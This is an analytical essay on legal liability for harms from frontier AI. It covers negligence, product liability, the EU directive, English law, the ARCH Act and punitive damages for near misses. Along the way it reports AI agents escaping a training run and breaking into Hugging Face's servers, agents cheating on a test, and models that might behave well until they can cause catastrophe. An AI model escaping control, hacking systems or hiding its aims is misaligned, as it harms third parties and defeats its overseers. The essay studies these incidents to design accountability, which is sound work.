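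An escaped training run is a better candidate for this kind of strict liability than a released model. Courts typically refuse to apply it to a dangerous object that has left the maker's possession, but a model in training is still on the laboratory's own machines, like explosives in the owner's shed.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. He seems likely to be right, because courts weigh usefulness and laboratories can point to many satisfied customers. Strict liability would then have to come from a legislature. Without it, plaintiffs must show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while standards of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing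 and controls, as it has in computer security.

### Product liability for a model nobody sold

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, though its strictness varies by state and in some respects it resembles negligence. It also applies only to products, and the few American courts that have considered the question have mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

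A product liability claim over an escaped training run faces a further obstacle, because the laboratory has not sold or supplied anything. It matters less that the hospital is not a customer, since a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can usually sue the carmaker. But the pedestrian's claim assumes that the carmaker had supplied the car. A model in training is more like an engine that explodes on a test bench and injures a neighbour. The neighbour's claim against the workshop's owner is about how the owner ran the test. Releasing the model later doesn't turn the earlier accident into one caused by a product on sale.

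Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would remove the first obstacle by classifying AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* reports that it would make developers liable for harm, including mental anguish and emotional distress, caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* lists inadequate training, testing and auditing among the forms of negligent design that the bill covers. The bill would also make developers liable for failing to give adequate warnings and impose strict liability for defective systems.

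This probably would not help the hospital. The bill's mention of training and testing is promising, but it may cover only how a developer prepares a system for users. Hawley presented the bill as a way for parents and consumers to sue over AI products that harm them, and a model used only internally has no consumers. Congress could settle this by defining "product" to include a model that the laboratory runs only for itself.

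Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would make developers spend time and money on excessive safety while foreign competitors moved ahead. As of June 2026, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, listed no action beyond its introduction in the Senate.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does much of what the AI LEAD Act would do in the United States. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that come onto the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal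 link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive explicitly covers software that keeps learning after it is sold. Suppose a laboratory sells an assistant that learns from its users, and after six months it begins to delete files from their home computers. Under the old approach, the manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control, and being able to send out updates counts as control. If the learning changes the product substantially, the law treats the result as a new product that came onto the market on the day of the change. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles,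 whoever designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. A laboratory might well use this defence for a self-improving model, but it has to keep up with research on such models for as long as it controls its own.

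The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the victim knows, or should know, which company is responsible, which would help people harmed by an agent that nobody can identify at first.

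But the hospital cannot claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons (human beings, not companies or institutions) have that right, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss after a break-in by a defective AI product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is injured because the agent altered her medical record | Yes | Personal injury |
| The agent deletes family photographs from a home computer | Yes, if restoring them costs money or is impossible | Private data |
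| The agent reads a patient's record but changes nothing | No | A breach of privacy alone does not qualify |
| The hospital spends $2 million on repairs | No | The hospital is not a natural person |

The patient's claim could also fail if the agent escaped from a training run. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Under the European Union's definition, a product not yet on the market is put into service when someone first uses it commercially in a member state. Since a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, a laboratory that lets an unreleased model write code in its Dublin office may have put the model into service. If the agent instead escaped from a training run in Texas, the patient would have to persuade a court that its intrusion into a server in Lyon was a "use" of the product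 in the Union, which would be a strained reading.

The recitals exempt a manufacturer if another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. This would protect a laboratory if thieves stole its model, but not if an agent escaped by itself, because the agent is not another person.

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so a European hospital could still sue under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but abandoned it in early 2025.

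### English law and autonomous acts

English law shows how far negligence can go without new legislation. On 7 July 2026, days before the intrusion at Hugging Face, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* set out how existing law applies to harms that nobody intended. It concluded that England does not need a wholly new liability regime for AI. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, and its statement does not bind any court.

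The taskforce reached much the same result on autonomy as AB 316, but by legal reasoning instead of a statute. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it, or should have. Greater autonomy thus tends to strengthen the case against the developer. A laboratory that lets agents run a training loop for days without approval cannot easily show that someone else made the decisions.

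The taskforce was more lenient towards developers whose customers cause the harm. It compared them to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for a stabbing, and thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since a misused AI model could do far more damage than a knife. Neither of the taskforce's arguments helps a laboratory whose agent escapes from training, because there is no customer and the laboratory is the developer, the deployer and the user at once.

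If a laboratory failed to keep logs of what its agent did, an English court may also draw inferences in the hospital's favour. Where science could not establish which of several careless employers had caused a worker's disease, the courts have accepted proof that each had materially increased the risk. This rule might suit a case in which two laboratories' agents had been in the same system, but the courts have so far confined it to personal injury, so it would probably not cover the hospital's repair bill.

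Product liability is of little use in England for now. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, and the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing whether it should extend to software. The taskforce also accepted that, unless courts develop the law further, they may find it difficult to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable.

### Waiting for the courts

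Some scholars think this development should be left to judges. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of injuries, contracts and crimes is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. He also argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed, changing information that good technology rules require, and that the largest companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. An existing duty of care also applies to a training run without lawmakers first having to define the term.

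The strongest objection is that courts are slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a final judgment can take several years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle, which leaves later courts no precedent. The prospect of long litigation may make laboratories more careful, but they still won't know which precautions a court will demand. A ruling on the monitors used in 2026 might come when those monitors are long obsolete and agents are doing far more of the work. It would also require a plaintiff who has a large, traceable loss and refuses to settle. Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate if it chose to sue.

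## Should the laboratory pay even if it was careful?

Suppose the laboratory in the hospital example took every precaution a court could require. It monitored the training run, answered every alert and tested the sandbox, but an agent still escaped and did $2 million of damage. In a negligence case, the laboratory would owe nothing and the hospital would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the laboratory would pay. Some scholars and campaigners want to add the training of frontier models to the abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, for which American courts already impose strict liability.

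### The rule on abnormally dangerous activities

A quarry company that blasts a stone through a neighbour's roof has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a standard jury instruction, makes the company liable for the harm "regardless of the amount of care used". ("Ultrahazardous" means abnormally dangerous.) A court may make an exception if the victim knew of the danger and chose to go near it, but that would rarely be true of someone harmed by an escaped AI agent.

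Judges often use the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American case law, to decide which other activities to treat like blasting. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes the Second Restatement's list of factors, which includes the size of the risk, how much reasonable care reduces it, how great the harm is likely to be, how common and valuable the activity is, and whether it suits the place where it happens.

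Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the Third Restatement's rule, which has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A laboratory could therefore use the value of its models as a defence under the Second Restatement but not under the Third. But the Third Restatement's rule covers only physical harm and stops applying once an activity becomes common.

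### Does training a frontier model belong on the list?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. The tiger is the better comparison because it acts on its own and its owner is still liable for the harm it causes.

Keith Porcaro (2026) applied the rule to the Hugging Face break-in in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. He argues that advanced models create a risk to digital infrastructure that no safeguard fully removes. Strict liability would also mean that judges and juries don't have to decide what reasonable care is at the edge of current research.

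Porcaro calls the break-in a perfect example, but it may be a poor one, because OpenAI had left safeguards off and its staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert. Those facts suggest carelessness, and negligence law may be enough to deal with that. Strict liability matters when a careful laboratory has an accident. The Third Restatement requires the risk to remain highly significant despite that care, and nobody has yet shown that it does. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of data theft or financial loss, and what happened at Hugging Face was mostly data theft.

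The other condition, that the activity is uncommon, could fail with time. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects more companies, including foreign ones, to learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. Training such models will then look more common. A court could therefore withdraw strict liability just as more companies create the risk.

A more general argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to limit how much of a risky activity they undertake. Suppose each automated training loop has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 million break-in even with every reasonable precaution, and a laboratory runs 10,000 loops a year. It should expect ten break-ins a year, costing $20 million in total. Under negligence law, the laboratory pays nothing for these, so it has no financial reason to run fewer loops. Under strict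 liability, it pays an average of $2,000 per loop, so a sensible laboratory would skip any loop worth less than that.

In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that when current science can neither predict nor prevent a failure, a plaintiff cannot point to a precaution the laboratory should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to go ahead as the careless act. A drug company, for example, breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 British case, Lord Reid remarked that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk, though the club in that case won because the risk was small.

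This is a good answer when the work is so dangerous that nobody should have started it. It is less convincing for the 10,000 loops. Ramakrishnan concedes that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier. A jury is no more likely to ask whether any one of the year's training loops was worth the risk.

### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

A legislature can settle these questions by declaring frontier training abnormally dangerous. Tsalidis' *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a model state bill that does this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published it in July 2026.

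Future of Life Institute (2024) had already recommended strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems. For the next tier down, it recommended presuming the company negligent unless it could prove that it had been careful. The Institute for Law & AI had also recommended that Congress establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI. The ARCH Act keeps strict liability but drops that middle tier, and it applies only when the harm is catastrophic.

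Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from everything a single developer's models do over twelve months. A hundred unrelated deaths in a year, such as suicides that plaintiffs could link to one company's chatbots, would qualify. The cut-off also makes one family's rights depend on what happens to other people. The family of someone who dies in March may have to prove negligence, but a hundredth death in December would presumably make the laboratory strictly liable for all 100 deaths.

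The central clause makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, without regard to fault. It does not require the developer to have released the model. But the preceding clause classes the "development, training, and release" of a model as the dangerous activity, and a developer whose agent escaped from a training run would argue that "and" requires all three. A court would probably reject this argument because the central clause is so broad, but a legislature could remove the doubt by changing "and" to "or".

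The ARCH Act goes further on autonomy than California's AB 316, which stops a laboratory from blaming the agent's autonomy but still lets it argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Under the ARCH Act, it is no defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

The bill also extends liability along the "chain of development", meaning the frontier developers whose work on the model, or on a predecessor, contributed to the capabilities or deployment settings behind the harm. The chain includes whoever made the base model, even if another company later fine-tuned it (trained it further for a narrower purpose) or trained a new model on its outputs. It excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to treat as a cause.

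All developers in the chain are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. That developer must then recover the others' shares from them.

The chain does not fit self-improving systems neatly. Suppose one laboratory rents another's model to write training code for a new model and grade the new model's attempts. The rented model may have done more than any person to make the new one, but the new one does not contain its parameters. It is unclear whether the rented model counts as a "predecessor", which determines whether the company that rented it out could owe billions.

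Under the bill, a company that releases a model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or from any model derived from them. The bill does not define "high-capability AI model", the term this clause uses, but it presumably means a frontier model.

The bill exempts companies that deploy models or build them into products, resellers, end users, accredited universities, and suppliers of computing power, datasets and evaluation tools. The exemption does not apply to a business under common control with the developer, and victims may still sue exempt parties under other law. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the outside experts who built ExploitGym would not be liable under the ARCH Act. Individual managers with day-to-day authority over training might be liable, because the definition of a developer seems to include them.

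The remaining clauses bar a laboratory from using its terms of service to force victims into private arbitration or limit what it owes. They also bar it from making a customer promise to cover its losses, known as an indemnity, unless the customer is a frontier developer too. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that laboratories use indemnities to push liability onto small companies that can't test or repair the model. Victims have six years from discovering the injury to sue. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such cap where critical infrastructure is involved.

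### A break-in and a loop of small runs

The break-in at Hugging Face probably falls well below every threshold. There are no reports of deaths or physical injuries. The intrusion into the company's servers is hardly a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If the repairs cost $2 million, as in the hospital example, it would take more than 500 such break-ins in a year to pass $1 billion. Replacing stolen passwords is also unlikely to count as repairing property damage. Hugging Face would therefore still have to rely on negligence.

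If the agents had instead shut down a regional power grid, OpenAI could not have defended itself by describing its precautions or by saying that the agents had surprised it. The dispute would have been about causation and the size of the losses.

The Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), looks more useful for smaller losses. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would allow joint and several liability across the supply chain. But the plaintiff would have to show the model was defective, and a laboratory could still argue it had never supplied the research model to anyone.

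It is also unclear whether the ARCH Act would treat a loop of many small training runs as one run. Under the Act, a frontier developer is a company that has conducted or directed "a training run using aggregate computational resources exceeding" 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. (The number is in square brackets, so a state could change it.) Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model and lets agents improve it in 300 rounds, each using 10^24 operations. The rounds add up to 3 × 10^26, but each is far below the limit. The start-up is a frontier developer if the whole loop counts as one run, on the ground that each round starts from the weights the last one produced, but not if each round is a separate run. The word "aggregate" supports treating the loop as one run, but it could also just mean all the chips used in a single run.

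On the first reading, the start-up that ran the loop is exempt, but the laboratory that released the original weights is liable for any foreseeable catastrophe, even if it had never heard of the start-up.

The test in the bill applies to the company, so once a company has completed a run above 10^26 operations, the size of its later runs should not matter. The Institute's summary instead describes a test of whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If a court read the bill that way, a large laboratory could also escape liability for a capable model that its loop had trained with fewer operations. A clause adding up all the computing that went into a model and its predecessors would deal with both problems.

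### When one company fine-tunes another's model

Suppose Firm A trains a base model and Firm B fine-tunes it into an agent that runs factory equipment. The agent gets into the control systems of other companies and wrecks $3 billion worth of machinery. The victims sue both firms. The court considers how much each firm's work contributed to the agent's capabilities and to the settings in which it ran, and how close each was to the harm. It attributes 30% to Firm A and 70% to Firm B. (All the numbers are invented.)

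| Situation | Firm A ends up paying | Firm B ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Both are frontier developers and can pay | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Both are frontier developers, but Firm B has only $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Firm B has never done a run above 10^26 | $3 billion | Nothing under the ARCH Act |

In the first situation, the victims can collect full compensation from whichever firm is easier to sue, and the firms settle the shares between themselves. In the second, Firm B lacks the money to pay its share, so joint and several liability makes Firm A cover the shortfall. In the third, Firm A is the only possible defendant under the bill, although it contributed less to the accident. The victims could still sue Firm B for negligence, but Firm A can't rely on an indemnity from Firm B, because the bill makes such clauses void.

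Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a laboratory licenses its model to a university, the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts any court would make the laboratory pay unless the laboratory had reason to suspect the university would be careless. One misdiagnosis would not trigger the ARCH Act, but 100 deaths from misdiagnosis would. The careful laboratory would then be strictly liable, while the careless university would pay only if someone proved negligence, and Ramakrishnan thinks that result would be wrong.

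The Institute's argument about small companies is convincing when the fault lies in the base model. When the fault lies in the fine-tuning, a better rule would let the laboratory recover a share of the damages from whoever fine-tuned the model. Otherwise the laboratory might stop licensing its models to universities, or do the fine-tuning itself.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a simpler arrangement, based on the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for the worst AI accidents, up to a limit, and claimants would not have to prove fault. Having a single defendant reduces the cost of litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. But where several companies have trained a model in turn, the law would have to specify in advance which of them is the developer.

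### Making the operator answer for the agent's acts

Another proposal from the summer of 2026 would treat anything a model does as if the company running it had done it. OpenAI itself would count as having hacked Hugging Face, and where liability depends on intent, the court would consider what the AI agents intended. Supporters would apply this rule to corporate crimes as well as claims for damages.

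This would require no minimum level of harm, so it would help Hugging Face far more than the ARCH Act would. It would also remove the main obstacle in computer-crime law, which is that no human at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. The agents' recorded reasoning could serve as evidence of what they were trying to do.

Judges and juries might well refuse to accept that software has intentions, and a model's written reasoning may not match what actually drives its behaviour. Courts also don't need to decide whether software has intentions in order to award damages. A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops generally has to pay for the crops, regardless of the animals' intent, but is not prosecuted for trespass. Making the operator of an AI system pay for the damage regardless of intent would achieve most of what a rule based on the software's intent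 would, and it would reserve criminal law for people who knew what they were doing.

The two proposals also differ in whom they leave out. If a small company runs an open-weight model that causes harm, the operator rule covers only the company, while the ARCH Act covers only the laboratory that trained the model. When a laboratory's own agent escapes from training, the laboratory is both developer and operator, so either rule would apply to the right defendant.

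An operator rule would still need to define who is running an agent that has moved to someone else's machines. If the agent that took over a Modal customer's application in July had launched further attacks from there, neither Modal nor its customer should have had to pay for the damage. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable. That would be harsh on a host whose machines an agent had hijacked, so the rule should treat whoever started the agent as its operator.

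### Would strict liability do more harm than good?

A common objection is that frontier AI is not much like dynamite or nuclear waste, because everyone agrees on what those can do, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The objection is fair for the largest risks but not for break-ins, which three laboratories have reported. The ARCH Act also avoids part of the disagreement by applying only after a catastrophe has happened, so laboratories will owe nothing under it if the sceptics are right.

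Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a laboratory's customers pay for only part of the good a model does, so a rule that makes the laboratory bear all the harm gives it too strong a reason to limit what the model does. For example, someone might use the programming skills a model taught them to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the laboratory pay for the theft would encourage it to have the model teach everyone less. A laboratory that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse too many honest questions.

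In response, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the laboratory's decision whether to answer a particular question, because the laboratory would still gain by refusing and no government could set a subsidy for each kind of answer.

Ramakrishnan is probably right about released models, but his argument is much weaker for an agent that escapes from training. In that case the laboratory is deciding how securely to run its own experiment, without having to weigh helping a million honest users against stopping one criminal. The main public benefit at risk is safety testing, since a laboratory might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities if it had to pay for every accident. The difference between the two cases suggests a narrower rule than either proposal, under which a laboratory would be strictly liable for any damage,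 however small, done by an agent that escapes from its own systems. The careful laboratory would then pay the hospital's $2 million, which is a small sum for a company training frontier models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to platform technologies such as electricity, whose providers have broad protection when customers misuse them. The comparison is weaker for harm that occurs without misuse. An electricity company does not pay when a burglar uses a power drill, but it may well have to pay when its own power line starts a fire. The paper also predicts that any liability regime for frontier AI would amount to strict liability in practice. If so, careful laboratories would already be paying for accidents under negligence law, and an explicit strict liability rule would at least save the cost of arguing about fault.

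Another objection is that liability would hurt small companies most. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argued that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The ARCH Act largely avoids disadvantaging smaller developers by exempting companies below the computing limit, although they might pay indirectly if laboratories raised their prices.

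The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects what laboratories find out and what the public learns. Under negligence, a laboratory that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which gives it a reason not to look. Strict liability weakens that reason, because the laboratory pays whether it knew or not. But in negligence cases, plaintiffs have to investigate a company's internal decisions, and some of what they find becomes public. Ramakrishnan cites studies suggesting that companies fear the resulting damage to their reputation more than the money. Under strict liability, a victim could collect without anyone learning about those decisions, such as why a monitor was off.

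Highly capable systems could cause accidents that cost more than any laboratory owns, which weakens strict liability in particular. It is also hard to define which abilities are dangerous enough to qualify. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself clearly does, but Ramakrishnan asks whether a model does if it can only find weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. The ARCH Act covers models "capable of causing" catastrophic harm, which will be easy to prove after a catastrophe, but a laboratory may not know beforehand whether it is covered.

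### The political prospects

Some legislators want to limit liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, with thresholds close to those in the ARCH Act, including 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. For harms above these thresholds, the bill would protect a laboratory from lawsuits if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A laboratory that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid paying for a catastrophe in Illinois, whereas a state that adopted the ARCH Act would make even a careful laboratory pay.

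OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, before the break-ins became public. Washington has since become less friendly to the laboratories. Grande reported on 30 September that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). A week later, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). This is not the same as strict liability, and the draft came from one member of one party.

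A reversed burden of proof might have better prospects. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by doing something that would be a crime for a person, the jury should be allowed to infer carelessness without further evidence. In a stronger version, the laboratory would have to prove that it had been careful. This resembles the presumption of negligence that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2024 for its middle tier. The hospital would no longer have to find out which monitor was missing, and a laboratory that could prove it had taken every reasonable precaution would still owe nothing.

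## Can damages deter a harm too large to pay for?

A frontier laboratory could pay the hospital's $2 million under either negligence or strict liability, but neither rule can make it pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Such a company is judgment-proof, and once it faces bankruptcy, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, by Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that someone might use an AI system to release a worse virus.

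After some catastrophes, there would be nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls these harms "practically non-compensable", along with harms too expensive for any company or insurer to cover. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably falls into this group. If so, laboratories would still have a reason to take too much risk even if the legal system compensated every victim it could.

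### How insolvency weakens the incentive

In Ramakrishnan's example, a laboratory with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. Under strict liability, the laboratory's expected cost is the price of the programme plus the probability of the damage multiplied by $5 billion. The expected cost to society is the price of the programme plus the same probability multiplied by $200 billion. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his numbers.

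| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the laboratory | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The laboratory does best with the basic programme, and society with the comprehensive one.

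Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a laboratory that takes more care has a better chance of persuading a jury that it owes nothing. His numbers support this only in part. If a jury would certainly find the basic programme careless, the advanced programme becomes the cheapest choice when it gives the laboratory more than a 60% chance of winning in court. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million even if it removes all risk of liability, so the laboratory would rather be careless at an expected cost of $60 million. A court applying the Hand formula should require the comprehensive programme, since the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected loss, but the laboratory would ignore that requirement because it has too little to lose. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem remains severe under negligence.

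A laboratory that has already caused a ruinous accident might become less careful. The lawsuit could take years, and during that time a risky new project might earn enough to save the laboratory. If the project causes a second accident, the laboratory loses only what it was about to lose anyway. Ramakrishnan fears that a laboratory in this position would race faster towards more powerful AI.

### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for the risk

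*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, January 2024) proposed that courts make laboratories pay for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens. Courts would do this after a near miss, a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. They would award the victim ordinary damages for the loss and add punitive damages for the larger risk the laboratory had taken.

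Let N be the expected harm that no court could ever make the laboratory pay for, and q the chance that the same conduct leads to a near miss for which a victim can sue and win. In the simplest case, the punitive award is

N / q

Suppose training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the award for a near miss is $1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion. The laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of paying it, so it expects to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm it imposed on everyone else. It would therefore spend up to $1 billion to remove that risk.

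An award of $100 billion may itself be too large to pay. A laboratory with $50 billion in assets can pay only half of it, so it would act as if the catastrophic risk were half as large. The formula works fully only if q, the chance of a near miss, is at least N divided by the laboratory's assets, which is 2% here. As near misses become rarer, the award has to be larger and a smaller share of it can be collected.

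Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a fuller version for dividing the punitive damages among several victims:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the punitive award to one victim, C<sub>P</sub> is that victim's ordinary damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm that the laboratory should have expected. The last fraction compares how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk with the average for all the compensable harm the laboratory might cause, E<sub>A</sub>. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. So the owner of a server that an escaped agent attacked would receive a much larger punitive award than someone who lost the same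 amount because a chatbot misread a tax form.

If the only possible near miss would do $2 million of harm and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, C<sub>T</sub> is $20,000. C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub> is therefore 100, and the award is again $100 billion. But Weil also writes that a jury could estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system had actually done, which would make C<sub>T</sub> $2 million and the award only $1 billion. The laboratory would have a 1 in 100 chance of paying that, so it would expect to pay $10 million for a $1 billion risk. To deter as much as Weil intends, a statute based on his formula would have to define C<sub>T</sub> as the expected harm.

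### Will there be near misses?

Weil's example of a near miss is an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The system is clearly pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, but it reveals this in a way that people can survive. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP interview, he adds the case of a system that tries to seize resources and fails. The scheme can work before any laboratory has paid such an award, as long as laboratories expect to pay when a near miss happens.

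These examples were hypothetical at the time, but the break-ins of 2026 are real accidents of roughly this kind, and OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control suggests that small failures are common. However, Weil's argument depends on near misses that injure someone who then finds out who was responsible and sues. Most of the 80 may not meet those conditions, and Hugging Face has not sued.

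The more serious difficulty is that the most dangerous system might give no warning, because a system able to plan a catastrophe may also be able to behave well until it can succeed. Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well where laboratories expect near misses to be rare. He also worries that a laboratory could eliminate small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for example by training a model to avoid anything a victim might notice. The last fraction in his formula is supposed to limit this, but it only changes the size of an award after an accident, so it has no effect on a laboratory that has suppressed all the small accidents.

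### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate N from what the laboratory knew or should have known when it decided to train or release the system. Weil expects each side to bring experts, as in other trials, who would list the ways the system might have caused a catastrophe and assess how likely it was that the system could and would have caused one in each way. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate, because a laboratory's incentive depends on the award it expects on average, so errors matter only if they tend to be too high or too low.

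If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Weil's scheme, one expert might put the chance that July's evaluation would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, which makes N $1 million. Another might say 1 in 10,000, which makes it $1 billion. The first could point out that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the second that about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered. A jury could reasonably accept either estimate, and nobody would ever learn which was right, since the catastrophe did not happen. There is thus no way to discover whether juries tend to set N too high or too low.

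The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested leaving less to the jury by using a fixed formula, in which the award rises with the number of danger signs from a checklist that were present in the accident. Weil thinks the checklist is arbitrary and that many of its items, such as whether a system was improving itself, don't have yes-or-no answers. That objection has become stronger as laboratories have automated more of their research. A model that writes 80% of its successor's code under supervision is partly self-improving, which a yes-or-no item can't record.

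A tax equal to N would remove the need for near misses, because the laboratory would pay $1 billion before training. Weil favours such taxes for carbon emissions, where every tonne does the same damage. He rejects one for AI because two models of the same size can differ greatly in risk, and nobody can measure the difference in advance. After an accident, a jury has some evidence of the model's risk that a tax collector would not have had.

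### Would the law allow such awards?

Under current American law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, so a laboratory that was merely careless would not owe them. There is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards more than nine times as large will rarely be acceptable. Punitive damages of $100 billion on top of $2 million in ordinary damages would be 50,000 times as large.

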